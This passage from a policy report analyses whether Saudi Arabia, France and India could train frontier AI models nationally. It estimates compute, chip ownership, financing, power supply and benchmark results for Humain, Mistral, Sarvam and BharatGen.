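G42 no longer has this problem, at least for now. Hancock reports that the United States recently moved the UAE into a more favourable export group, A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. To keep that access after 2027, G42 would have to change its structure, and its executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, but Soliman, whom Hancock interviewed, thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Such an arrangement could get Humain more chips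 but give foreigners more say over them.

Saudi Arabia's ties with China complicate the request. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a commentary on the region's AI strategies, contrasts Humain with G42, which had to give up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese firms to secure Microsoft's investment in 2024. Huawei still has a role in the Saudi 5G network, and Washington has so far approved chips for Humain without demanding a similar break. The commentary suggests that the size of the US-Saudi relationship may make such a demand politically harder. Dent wants Washington to offer the Saudis a phased path to more chips, but only with monitoring of their use and enforceable limits on Chinese access. Under that plan, every expansion would still need American approval.

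Humain may not need another big licence to reach goal A (matching the best models of late 2026). Its cloud should have about 12,500 Nvidia chips once it reaches 35.1 megawatts. Even if the Rubins were no faster than GB300s, those chips would amount to 31,000 H100-equivalents and could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that is three times as many H100-equivalents as the allowance for goal A, which includes experiments. If efficiency only doubles each year, which is the more cautious assumption, the allowance is 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the cloud might still reach it because the Rubins will be faster. But to train the model, the government would have to move ministries and paying customers off most of the cloud for months.

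### ALLAM and the models built on foreign ones

Saudi Arabia has less experience than the UAE of training large models from scratch. Its best-known model family is ALLAM, which the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority started before Humain existed. The authority made the largest of the early versions, with 70 billion parameters, by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. It trained only a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. Humain Chat launched in August 2025 with a 34-billion-parameter version, a tenth the size of the UAE's K2 Horizon.

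Humain's newer work also starts from other companies' models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure* reports that Humain would use Nvidia's open Nemotron technology to train Humain Chat. In late summer 2026, Humain unveiled an Arabic model built on one from the Chinese company MiniMax. Dent lists this among the signs that Riyadh is hedging.

This is a sensible way to get good Arabic models cheaply, and nobody can take back an open-weight model that Humain has already downloaded. But it gives Saudi engineers little practice at pretraining, the most expensive part of a frontier run and the one where a newcomer can waste the most money. Humain doesn't claim to be at the frontier. In November 2025 its press releases called its models the most advanced Arabic ones built in the Arab world, and by August 2026 they called them "some of" the most advanced. Microsoft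 has agreed to include ALLAM in its products, which suggests that the model is useful in Arabic but not that it competes with Claude or GPT in general ability.

### Money, researchers and war

Humain's rich owner, PIF, wants to spend less and has told its companies to rely less on state money. Humain is preparing to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. According to Hancock, Humain also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion data-centre fund from other investors.

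Humain needs much more money than this. In 2025 Amin estimated that the build-out to 2034 would cost about $77 billion. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 2 gigawatts, including chips. This is enough for the 2030 target but not for 6 gigawatts. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that building even half of the data centres announced in the kingdom would require up to $32 billion of debt, which Semafor reports is probably more than Saudi banks would lend on their own.

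The state is still lending, but in small amounts. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies breaks this down into a $293 million loan for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and a $373 million loan for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. It interprets the larger loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. Connections are also much cheaper: at the same price per megawatt as in the first loan, chips for the full gigawatt would cost nearly $12 billion. A training cluster for goal A would fit within the 25 megawatts, so tight budgets are a far greater threat to the big campuses than to a modest national model.

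Money will not solve the shortage of researchers so easily. Dent notes that the kingdom still relies heavily on foreign expertise and hardware. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 Saudis in cloud computing and generative AI, but such courses mostly produce people who can use models and keep services running. Woodward and Rogoyski think that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability, partly because money alone doesn't buy the leading labs' accumulated know-how. Their reasoning applies well to Humain for goals B and C. For goal A, much of the know-how will be public by 2030, and a small team might be enough if Humain gave it a steady supply of chips.

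Dent reports that companies are staying in the Gulf after the wartime strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, but are paying more for insurance and protection. Humain has acquired 211 plots of land around Saudi Arabia, which lets it spread out its sites and connect them by several fibre routes. As in the UAE, dispersed sites are better suited to running models for users than to a very large training run.

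In 2019 strikes on Aramco's Abqaiq plant halted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, but spare capacity and fast repairs restored full output within weeks. AI chips destroyed in a similar attack would be harder to replace, because Humain has few spares and would need American permission to import more.

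## France: private investment pledges, Mistral and nuclear power

The French company Mistral AI trains very large models from scratch on chips in its own data centres, which isn't clearly true of any lab in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Mistral launched in Paris in 2023 and released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026. France also generates more electricity than it uses, mostly in nuclear reactors, and foreign investors want to build data centres there.

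France's main problem is scale. Training Mistral Large 4 probably took about a twenty-fifth of the 5×10^26 FLOP assumed earlier for a top run in late 2026, and most of the sites that could host a much larger run don't exist yet.

### The pledges

President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's reliable nuclear power and available land at a Paris summit of political and technology leaders in early 2025. The largest project from the summit was a €50 billion "AI Campus" at Fouju, a village outside Paris. Its funders are the Emirati investment fund MGX, France's state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026.

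Another large pledge has probably fallen through. Fluidstack, then a British company and now an American one, planned a roughly $10 billion site at Bosquel in northern France, on land the government had selected for data centres. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack now prefers to invest in the United States.

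A smaller project is much further along. The Dutch cloud company Nebius plans to open a data centre at Béthune, near Lille, at the end of 2026 and to invest €8 billion there in total, according to Mestayer's *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (2026). Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn are also betting on France as a European AI hub, according to Euronews' *VivaTech 2026* (2026).

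| Project | Announced sum | Investors | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju campus | €50 billion | Emirati, French and American | Public consultation in June; first phase due in 2028 |
| Bosquel | About $10 billion | American | Investor has reportedly dropped out |
| Béthune | €8 billion | Dutch | Due to open at the end of the year |
| Mistral's chips near Paris | $830 million | French company, mostly French banks | Financed in March |
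| Further chips for Mistral | "Multibillion-dollar" | American (Microsoft) | Agreed in July |

Pledges for the three named sites total about €67 billion. Foreign companies pledged all of the roughly €17 billion for Bosquel and Béthune, though Bosquel's half may never arrive. It is unclear how the four funders at Fouju divide the other €50 billion, so the foreign share of the total could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all.

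### The Fouju campus

The plans for Fouju include eleven buildings, 680 cooling systems and 613 backup generators. The regional environment authority estimates that the whole site would draw about 850 megawatts. If cooling and other overheads add 18% to the chips' consumption, as in the estimate for Abu Dhabi, about 720 megawatts would be left for computing, enough to run about 370,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents.

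In 90 days the campus could then perform nearly 3×10^27 FLOP. That is just about enough for the final run of goal B (staying a year behind the leaders) if the leaders' runs grow slowly. Chips delivered in 2028 or later will perform more computation per watt, so the finished campus could well hold twice as many H100-equivalents.

Mistral is paying about $60,000 for each of its own GB300s. At that price, 370,000 of them would cost $22 billion, or nearly two-fifths of the €50 billion pledged for Fouju. The remaining $36 billion seems a lot for eleven buildings and their power supply. Scaling Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE to a site of this size gives a total of about $32 billion, including chips. The €50 billion may therefore include replacing the chips when they age, or it may be a maximum that nobody expects to spend.

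In June 2026 the developers were still meeting residents. The environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary", a local environmental group had objected to the expected noise and pollution, and about 100 people had held a protest picnic. None of this is unusual for a large building project. The mayor supports the project, partly because the village has an annual budget of €650,000 and expects millions in tax from it. The developers plan to complete the first phase in 2028. Even if that phase were more than a year late, there would be time for a 90-day training run before the end of 2030, but only on the chips in that phase, and the phase's size is unclear.

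According to its website, the campus will provide computing for "companies specialising in new technologies and developing AI", which could describe almost any customer, French or American. Bpifrance and Mistral are among the funders, so France has more say than a host that contributes only land and power, but access to the chips still depends on the contracts with tenants. If the French funders secured a tenth of the finished campus for French labs, those labs would get about 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as in Mistral's recent order.

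### Mistral's chips

Mistral's order for 13,800 GB300s is the best evidence of nationally owned compute in France. In March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to buy them for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which the French company Eclairion built. Five of the seven lenders are French, including Bpifrance. The others are HSBC and the Japanese bank MUFG.

The order is equivalent to about 34,500 H100s. Mistral could use it to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 84 days. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take fourteen months, past the nine-month limit. The servers for these chips need about 27 megawatts. Laurent reports that the site will have 44 megawatts of computing equipment, so Mistral probably has, or plans to have, other chips there.

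For goal A (matching the best models of late 2026), these chips are more than three times the allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which assumes algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about 70% of the more cautious allowance of 50,000. Most answers to the five questions about control are also favourable. A French company owns the chips and runs the cluster, another French company built the data centre, and France doesn't need an American licence to import the chips. Only the chip supplier is clearly foreign. It is harder to tell who has contracted to use the chips, because Mistral also rents out computing power.

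In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to pay for a large part of Mistral's expansion in Europe. *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud will get access to Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft will receive no new shares, which Stanciuc interprets as a careful response to the EU's competition authorities, who had examined the relationship before. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*, the companies said Microsoft will also use the chips for "AI development", but they did not disclose how many it will use.

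Microsoft is the tenant and Mistral holds the administrator credentials, whereas at Stargate UAE American companies operate chips that an Emirati company probably owns. In a dispute, Mistral could probably keep the machines running without Microsoft's engineers, and the French state has emergency powers to requisition property. But in normal times Mistral can't train on chips it has promised to Microsoft, and it will hesitate to break the contract because it depends on Microsoft's money for its next chips.

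### Paying for a gigawatt

Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, published in August 2026, sets out a plan for up to 1 gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030. One gigawatt could power about 900,000 H100-equivalents today, and more by 2030.

To help finance the plan, Mistral is selling computing power before it exists. Customers commit money now to "European Compute Units", which they can spend on Mistral's computing services once the data centres open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that they commit for around five years and can't leave early. The first five are:

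- ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel-technology company
- Capgemini, a French consultancy
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group
- Caisse des Dépôts, a financial institution that belongs to the French state

Signed contracts are a sensible way to raise money, because banks lend more readily against them than against forecasts. They are weaker evidence of demand, because ASML is a major Mistral shareholder that led a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, and the French state has political reasons to support the company. The contracts also commit part of the future gigawatt of capacity to customers. However, a state that buys computing time this way could use it for a national training run, and France has made a small start through Caisse des Dépôts.

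In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined as new investors, and Bpifrance, ASML, Nvidia and several American venture-capital firms invested again. The new shares make up at most a seventh of the company.

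The share sale and the bank loan together come to a little over $4 billion, which is enough for a good model but not for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, including chips. The €3 billion would cover only about a month of Anthropic's current spending on computing. Mistral will therefore depend on customers, lenders and partners like Microsoft for most of the build-out, and each of them will probably want something in return. Nvidia is already a shareholder and the main supplier.

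The gigawatt is spread across Europe, so the French government would also have direct authority over only part of it. This hardly matters for a European programme, but a purely French one could lose access to the sites in other countries.

### Large 4

*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Mistral previewed the model on 6 October and released the weights later that month. The company hasn't published how many FLOP the training used, but we can estimate the number in two ways.

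The first estimate, based on the chips, is about 2×10^25 FLOP in 60 days. It assumes 40% utilisation and that each chip is about as fast as a GB300, which would make 4,000 of them equivalent to 10,000 H100s. If Mistral trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be up to twice as high.

The model's size gives a lower figure. Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the rule of thumb used for the Emirati models gives

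6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 9×10^24 FLOP

for 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, since Mistral has not published the number. To reach 2×10^25 FLOP, pretraining would have needed about 70 trillion tokens. Either Mistral used an unusually large amount of text, or the chips spent part of the two months on reinforcement learning or ran below 40% utilisation.

A range of 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP seems reasonable for Large 4's training compute. The model therefore probably exceeds the EU's "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25, but not California's threshold of 10^26. Two months on these chips would cost about $25 million at the $15,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025. That is less than 1% of what Mistral raised in September.

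Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training after the preview improved the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. If all 4,000 chips worked on this, the extra reinforcement learning took about 7×10^24 FLOP, a third as much as the original two months, and cost perhaps $9 million.

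The table compares Large 4 with the best other open-weight model on each test. Mistral published the scores. Outside companies produced some of them, but Mistral chose which tests and rivals to show.

| Test | Large 4 | Best open-weight rival shown |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks (DeepSWE v1.1, preview version) | 62% | GLM-5.3, 61% |
| Code good enough to accept into a project (FrontierCode 2.0) | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
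| Work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| Coding agents (Artificial Analysis index) | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same |
| Finding and fixing security flaws (Artificial Analysis index) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

In coding, Large 4 is level with or very slightly ahead of both rivals, which are Chinese, and it uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the coding-agent index. In security it is behind at least two Chinese models, although Mistral's announcement describes it as leading. Franzen also warns that DeepSWE scores depend on the software a model works through, and that the public leaderboard, which takes the best published setup for each model, shows different results from Mistral's chart.

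The gap to the best closed models is much wider. The data company Surge had evaluators compare answers to coding prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluators preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts, but to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%. Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's best model, so the gap to the target for goal A is even larger. These tests mostly cover coding and security, where Mistral concentrated its extra training, so they are weak evidence about science, mathematics or general reasoning.

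Still, Large 4 is the strongest evidence so far that a middle power could reach goal A. With about 300 researchers and fewer than a third of the chips in its March order, Mistral matched good Chinese open-weight models in coding. It has four years to catch up with Claude Fable 5.2, and its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, has suggested that larger models will follow. Goals B and C would take far more chips for experiments than Mistral has.

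### Public supercomputers and EU gigafactories

The French state has few AI chips of its own. Jean Zay, its main public supercomputer for AI research, has about 1,500 H100s and some older chips. Even if used for nothing else, the H100s would take more than five years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they could complete the final run for goal A in four months, but this would leave no computing capacity for experiments.

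Jean Zay's normal rules would make a months-long training run difficult. GENCI, the state agency for high-performance computing, divides the machine's time among many research projects, and the run would displace most of them. Alice Recoque, a much larger public machine planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel, will also have to reserve a share of its time for the EU, which is paying part of the cost.

Companies are getting easier access to public computers. In June 2026, AI Factory France, a programme led by GENCI, announced a scheme with Nvidia to simplify access to advanced computing and specialised AI services, according to ServerNews' *Франция развивает ИИ-инфраструктуру в сотрудничестве с NVIDIA* (2026). This should help start-ups adapt existing models, but it is unlikely to support a 10^26 FLOP training run, which takes about 70 million H100-hours.

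The EU also wants to support a few "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If these were GB300s, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE. It could complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in two months. A gigafactory in France would be the country's best chance of a large training run on partly public machines.

Whether a national lab could use the machine for a frontier run depends on how the owners divide the time. Private investors will expect paying customers, and other EU members will expect access for their own researchers. A lab that received a tenth of the machine would have 25,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Mistral has ordered. The rules would have to let one project use most of the chips for several months, but public supercomputers usually divide their capacity among many projects.

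### What nuclear power is worth

Mistral and the French government both present cheap nuclear power as France's great advantage in AI. In 2024 the country exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported. The Fouju campus would use 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, or about 8% of that surplus, if it drew its full 850 megawatts all the time. The surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, when many homes use electric heating, but a campus the size of Fouju still looks manageable.

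Low electricity prices matter much less than plentiful supply, because power is a small part of the cost of training. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large industrial customer, that costs about $610 million. The 900,000 H100-equivalents it would power cost $13.5 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 rate, so electricity makes up about 4.5% of the total. A competitor paying twice as much for power would have total costs less than 5% higher, and could make up the difference by raising utilisation from 40% to 42%.

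If the chips for a one-gigawatt site stand idle for a month because the grid connection is late, the owner loses about $1.1 billion worth of computing, nearly twice the site's annual electricity bill. France's spare power is therefore a real advantage if it gets data centres connected sooner than elsewhere. Surplus generation alone doesn't guarantee this, because a large site also needs new lines and substations, and local opposition can delay those as well as the buildings. Choosing sites in advance, as the government did at Bosquel, should save some time, but Bosquel lost its investor.

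Spare power attracts foreign companies as much as French ones. In July 2026 Mistral argued that France must reserve its cheap nuclear electricity for European firms instead of selling it to American technology giants (Stan, 2026, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*). Eight days later Mistral announced its deal with Microsoft.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Mistral would own the chips that Microsoft pays for, whereas an American company with its own data centre in France would take both the power and the computing capacity. But a strict reservation could also drive away the foreign money that Mistral needs to expand. A more practical option would be to offer fast grid connections only to data centres that reserve some of their chips for French labs.

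## India: the IndiaAI Mission and the private campuses beside it

The Indian government wants national AI models but owns very few of the chips that could train them. Under its IndiaAI Mission, private companies buy chips and the government subsidises the researchers and start-ups that rent them. Two of the groups it supports, the start-up Sarvam AI and the university-based consortium BharatGen, trained language models from scratch and showed them at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

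The mission's 38,231 chips don't form one cluster, though together they look like enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Sarvam's largest run used less than a hundredth of that much computation.

### How the mission works

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis that puts computing at over 40% of the budget. That is roughly half a billion dollars over five years, an amount Anthropic now spends on computing in less than a week.

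Companies join the scheme by bidding to supply each type of chip at the lowest hourly price. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), part of the Indian Institute of Science, describes how users get access in a brief from a project supported by Amazon's cloud division. Users apply through a government portal. Senior researchers get automatic approval for up to 50 chips and 5,000 chip-hours. A committee reviews larger requests and any request for a subsidy, which can cover up to 40% of the cost. Start-ups that build foundation models (large general-purpose models) can get a 100% subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

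An H100 costs more than the hourly price of about ₹65, or 74 cents, that officials advertise. The lowest bids for an H100 in May 2025 were ₹153 an hour on demand and ₹134 an hour by the month. With a 40% subsidy, the on-demand price would be ₹92, still cheap by international standards.

The IndiaAI Mission's GPU pool has grown slowly. It had 34,333 chips in May 2025 and 38,231 in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000, which Elets eGov notes would bring the total to 58,000. In October the official Digital India site still listed "more than 38 thousand" GPUs, and the bidding round then under way was for 10,000.

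Weak demand may be one reason. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India. The government is therefore likely to encourage the companies to sell computing power worldwide at commercial rates. These sales would keep the companies profitable, but a national lab that later wanted thousands of chips might find that foreign customers had already booked them.

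The new round guards against this. The government plans to buy five years of time on all 10,000 chips and allocate it to Indian users as they apply. If the chips are at least as fast as H100s, they would match the allowance for goal A (matching the best models of late 2026), assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They would help with a large training run only if they were in one cluster and the government gave most of them to one team.

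### Why 38,000 chips do not make a cluster

The 38,231 chips are of mixed types, and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts the number of providers at fifteen. If the chips were all H100s in a single cluster, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 76 days.

*India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (PIB, 2025), a government press release, lists prices for twelve families of chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, ranging from Nvidia's B200, at ₹323 an hour, to its L4, at ₹45. The L4 is a small chip, used mostly for running trained models, with about an eighth of an H100's speed. Engineers usually have to adapt their software to switch between makers, and a training run that mixed fast and slow chips would leave the fast ones idle much of the time.

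Some of the pool's compute may be hosted by outside cloud providers. One bidder, Vensysco, offers Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips under the names of Amazon's cloud machines, so it is presumably reselling Amazon's cloud.

The pool contains many good training chips. According to Business Standard, the first round brought in 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which are about as fast at arithmetic as H100s. But providers had installed only about half of the 34,333 approved chips by mid-2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. By November of that year the government had allocated 22,754 to users, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. The website veda.ng, citing The Economic Times, gives a much lower count: of the 33,099 chips that providers had committed, the government had assigned 12,638 and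 users were running 7,418.

Most users also need very little. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in ten days. (This figure presumably leaves out the main model builders, since Sarvam's chips alone would use it up in about three months.)

The Indian government's own machines are much smaller. It has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi, equivalent to roughly 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Together with an older machine, AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer in Pune, adds the equivalent of about 400 more. All three would together have about as much computing power as France's Jean Zay.

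### The largest allocations

Sarvam was the first start-up the mission chose to build a large model. It received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, and PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's total support at ₹246.72 crore, or about $28 million. At the monthly price above, that sum would cover about six months' rent for the chips.

BharatGen, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has since received the largest allocation to a single model builder. The allocation is 13,640 H100s, according to Analytics India Magazine. *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* reports almost the same number for one year and values the allocation at about $100 million. That is about $7,300 per chip for the year, half of what OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025.

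| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Who decides what they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government system ordered for Delhi | 1,100 | 3×10^24 | The government |
| Sarvam's allocation | 4,096 | 1.3×10^25 | Sarvam, while the allocation lasts |
| BharatGen's allocation | 13,640 | 4×10^25 | BharatGen, for a year |
| Whole pool, if every chip were an H100 in one cluster | 38,231 | 1.2×10^26 | Fifteen providers and their customers |

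BharatGen's chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in seven months, within the nine-month limit, if they all worked as one cluster. But the allocation is larger than the first round's entire supply of H100s, so the chips probably come from several providers and may be in different cities, which would make them hard to use as one cluster.

### Sarvam's models

Sarvam released two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the Delhi summit on 18 February 2026. The larger is slightly below the 120 billion parameters that the government had announced when it chose the company. Both are open-weight, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained them from scratch, entirely in India, on chips from the mission.

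The larger model learned from 12 trillion tokens of text and code and uses only 10.3 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to the model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4×10^23 FLOP

The smaller model uses 2.4 billion parameters per token but was trained on more text, 16 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.3×10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to both totals.

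Pretraining the 105-billion-parameter model therefore took about a fifth as much computation as the UAE's Falcon 180B in 2023, and almost 700 times less than the 5×10^26 FLOP assumed for a top run in late 2026. With 40% utilisation, 4,096 H100s could complete this pretraining in five days for less than $1 million at the mission's monthly price. That is about 3% of Sarvam's government support, so most of the money must have gone on other things, such as experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and speech models.

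The real run probably took longer than five days. *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, a customer story from the chip supplier NVIDIA, describes early clusters that were unreliable during month-long pretraining runs, and chips that were underused while slower processors prepared the text. If the large model took a month on all 4,096 chips, utilisation was about 7%. NVIDIA writes that its networking and software solved the problem, a claim it has a commercial interest in making. Still, learning to keep thousands of chips working together is valuable experience for a national lab.

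Sarvam published the scores below. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1 is a larger open-weight model from China, and Claude 4 Sonnet is a closed model.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 25) | 88.3% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
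| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Multi-step tasks with tools (Tau2) | 68.3% | 65.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0% | 50.6% | 57.6% | 66.6% |

These are good results for so little computation, except in software. But all three rivals came out in 2025, and Sarvam describes the larger ones as previous-generation models. Sarvam used Google's newer Gemini 3 to judge its Indian-language tests but left it out of these comparisons. The UAE's K2 Horizon, released about seven months later, scored 87.3% on the same science test and 32.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Sarvam's model scored 11.2%. Labs run such tests differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

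Sarvam's clearest strength is in Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into India's 22 official ("scheduled") languages, in both native and Latin script, and had Gemini 3 compare its answers with those of rival models. Its 105-billion-parameter model won 90% of comparisons on average. Sarvam designed the test, and answers were scored on fluency and correct script as well as useful content. Its models also split Indian words into fewer tokens than other open models do, which makes them cheaper to run in those languages.

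It is less clear how much the models depend on foreign work. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes chief executive Pratyush Kumar as saying that Sarvam built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency". But NVIDIA lists its Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used, and Sarvam's release post mentions prompts from open datasets.

### BharatGen's Param2

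BharatGen's Param2, also shown in Delhi, is smaller. It has 17 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion per token, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil language model. It covers English and India's 22 scheduled languages. If BharatGen trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, pretraining took about 3×10^23 FLOP, close to Sarvam's smaller model. BharatGen's previous model had 2.9 billion parameters and covered only Hindi and English.

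The consortium now wants to train a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than any it has trained so far. If the model resembled Mistral Large 4, pretraining would take about 9×10^24 FLOP, or only 19 days on BharatGen's chips at 40% utilisation. Finding enough good text and keeping 13,640 chips working together will probably be harder than getting the chips was.

### The private campuses

The largest data centres planned in India are not part of the mission. The conglomerate Reliance is planning a campus at Jamnagar in the western state of Gujarat, Google is planning one at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, and the Tata group has agreed to provide data-centre capacity for OpenAI. Each plan could reach about a gigawatt if the companies build everything they have announced. A gigawatt is enough for about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the mission's entire pool.

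The control test gives a different answer for each:

- **Google at Visakhapatnam.** Indian partners supply buildings, power and network links, but Google owns and operates the chips in its own cloud. An Indian lab could rent some of them as a customer. This is hosted compute.
- **Tata and OpenAI.** An Indian company would own the building. OpenAI is the customer, so it decides what runs on the capacity it reserves, whoever owns the chips.
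- **Reliance at Jamnagar.** An Indian company controls the land and much of the power supply, and it could also own and operate the chips. Reliance has the best chance of creating nationally owned compute at this scale, but it also has AI partnerships with Google and Meta. If foreign companies reserve most of the campus, Indian ownership won't leave much room for an Indian model.

American companies design the chips for all three, so American export rules still apply.

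Smaller Indian projects may matter more for a national model. NVIDIA reports that the engineering company Larsen & Toubro is expanding a data centre in Chennai to 30 megawatts and building a 40-megawatt one in Mumbai. If filled with AI chips, the two sites would hold the equivalent of about 63,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks. Larsen & Toubro calls the programme "sovereign", but it also wants large cloud companies as customers. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, is installing Nvidia B200 chips at the Chennai site.

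Sarvam has partnered with two state governments, with Odisha on a 50-megawatt computing hub and with Tamil Nadu on a research park that includes a 20-megawatt data centre. These sites would suit a national lab very well because a model builder is involved from the start. The Odisha hub could hold 45,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly the cautious allowance for goal A.

The Odisha hub would also be very expensive. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, 50 megawatts with chips would cost about $1.9 billion, more than the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports a $300 million funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion. The central government would receive a 1–2% stake in return for its subsidised computing, too small to give it much say over the company. Unless a much richer investor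 joins, the hub will probably open with only part of its planned capacity.

### Frontier models or Indian languages

In May 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, urged India's model builders to aim for the global top five in their fields. BharatGen's head, Rishi Bal, told Analytics India Magazine that the group chose a trillion parameters to "move the needle on what’s possible to build in India today", and that the project was also about building an ecosystem. In this view, a large training run is worth attempting partly because people learn from it, which matters because many of India's best AI researchers have moved abroad.

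Sahdev thinks the mission is spending its money on the wrong thing. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and chips are nearly worthless after about eight years. Sahdev argues that India's real advantage is its languages, and that good data in them won't appear without public money.

The point about chips is strong for goal A, because that goal takes fewer chips the longer a government waits. But a team that got no chips until 2029 would have no practice running a large cluster.

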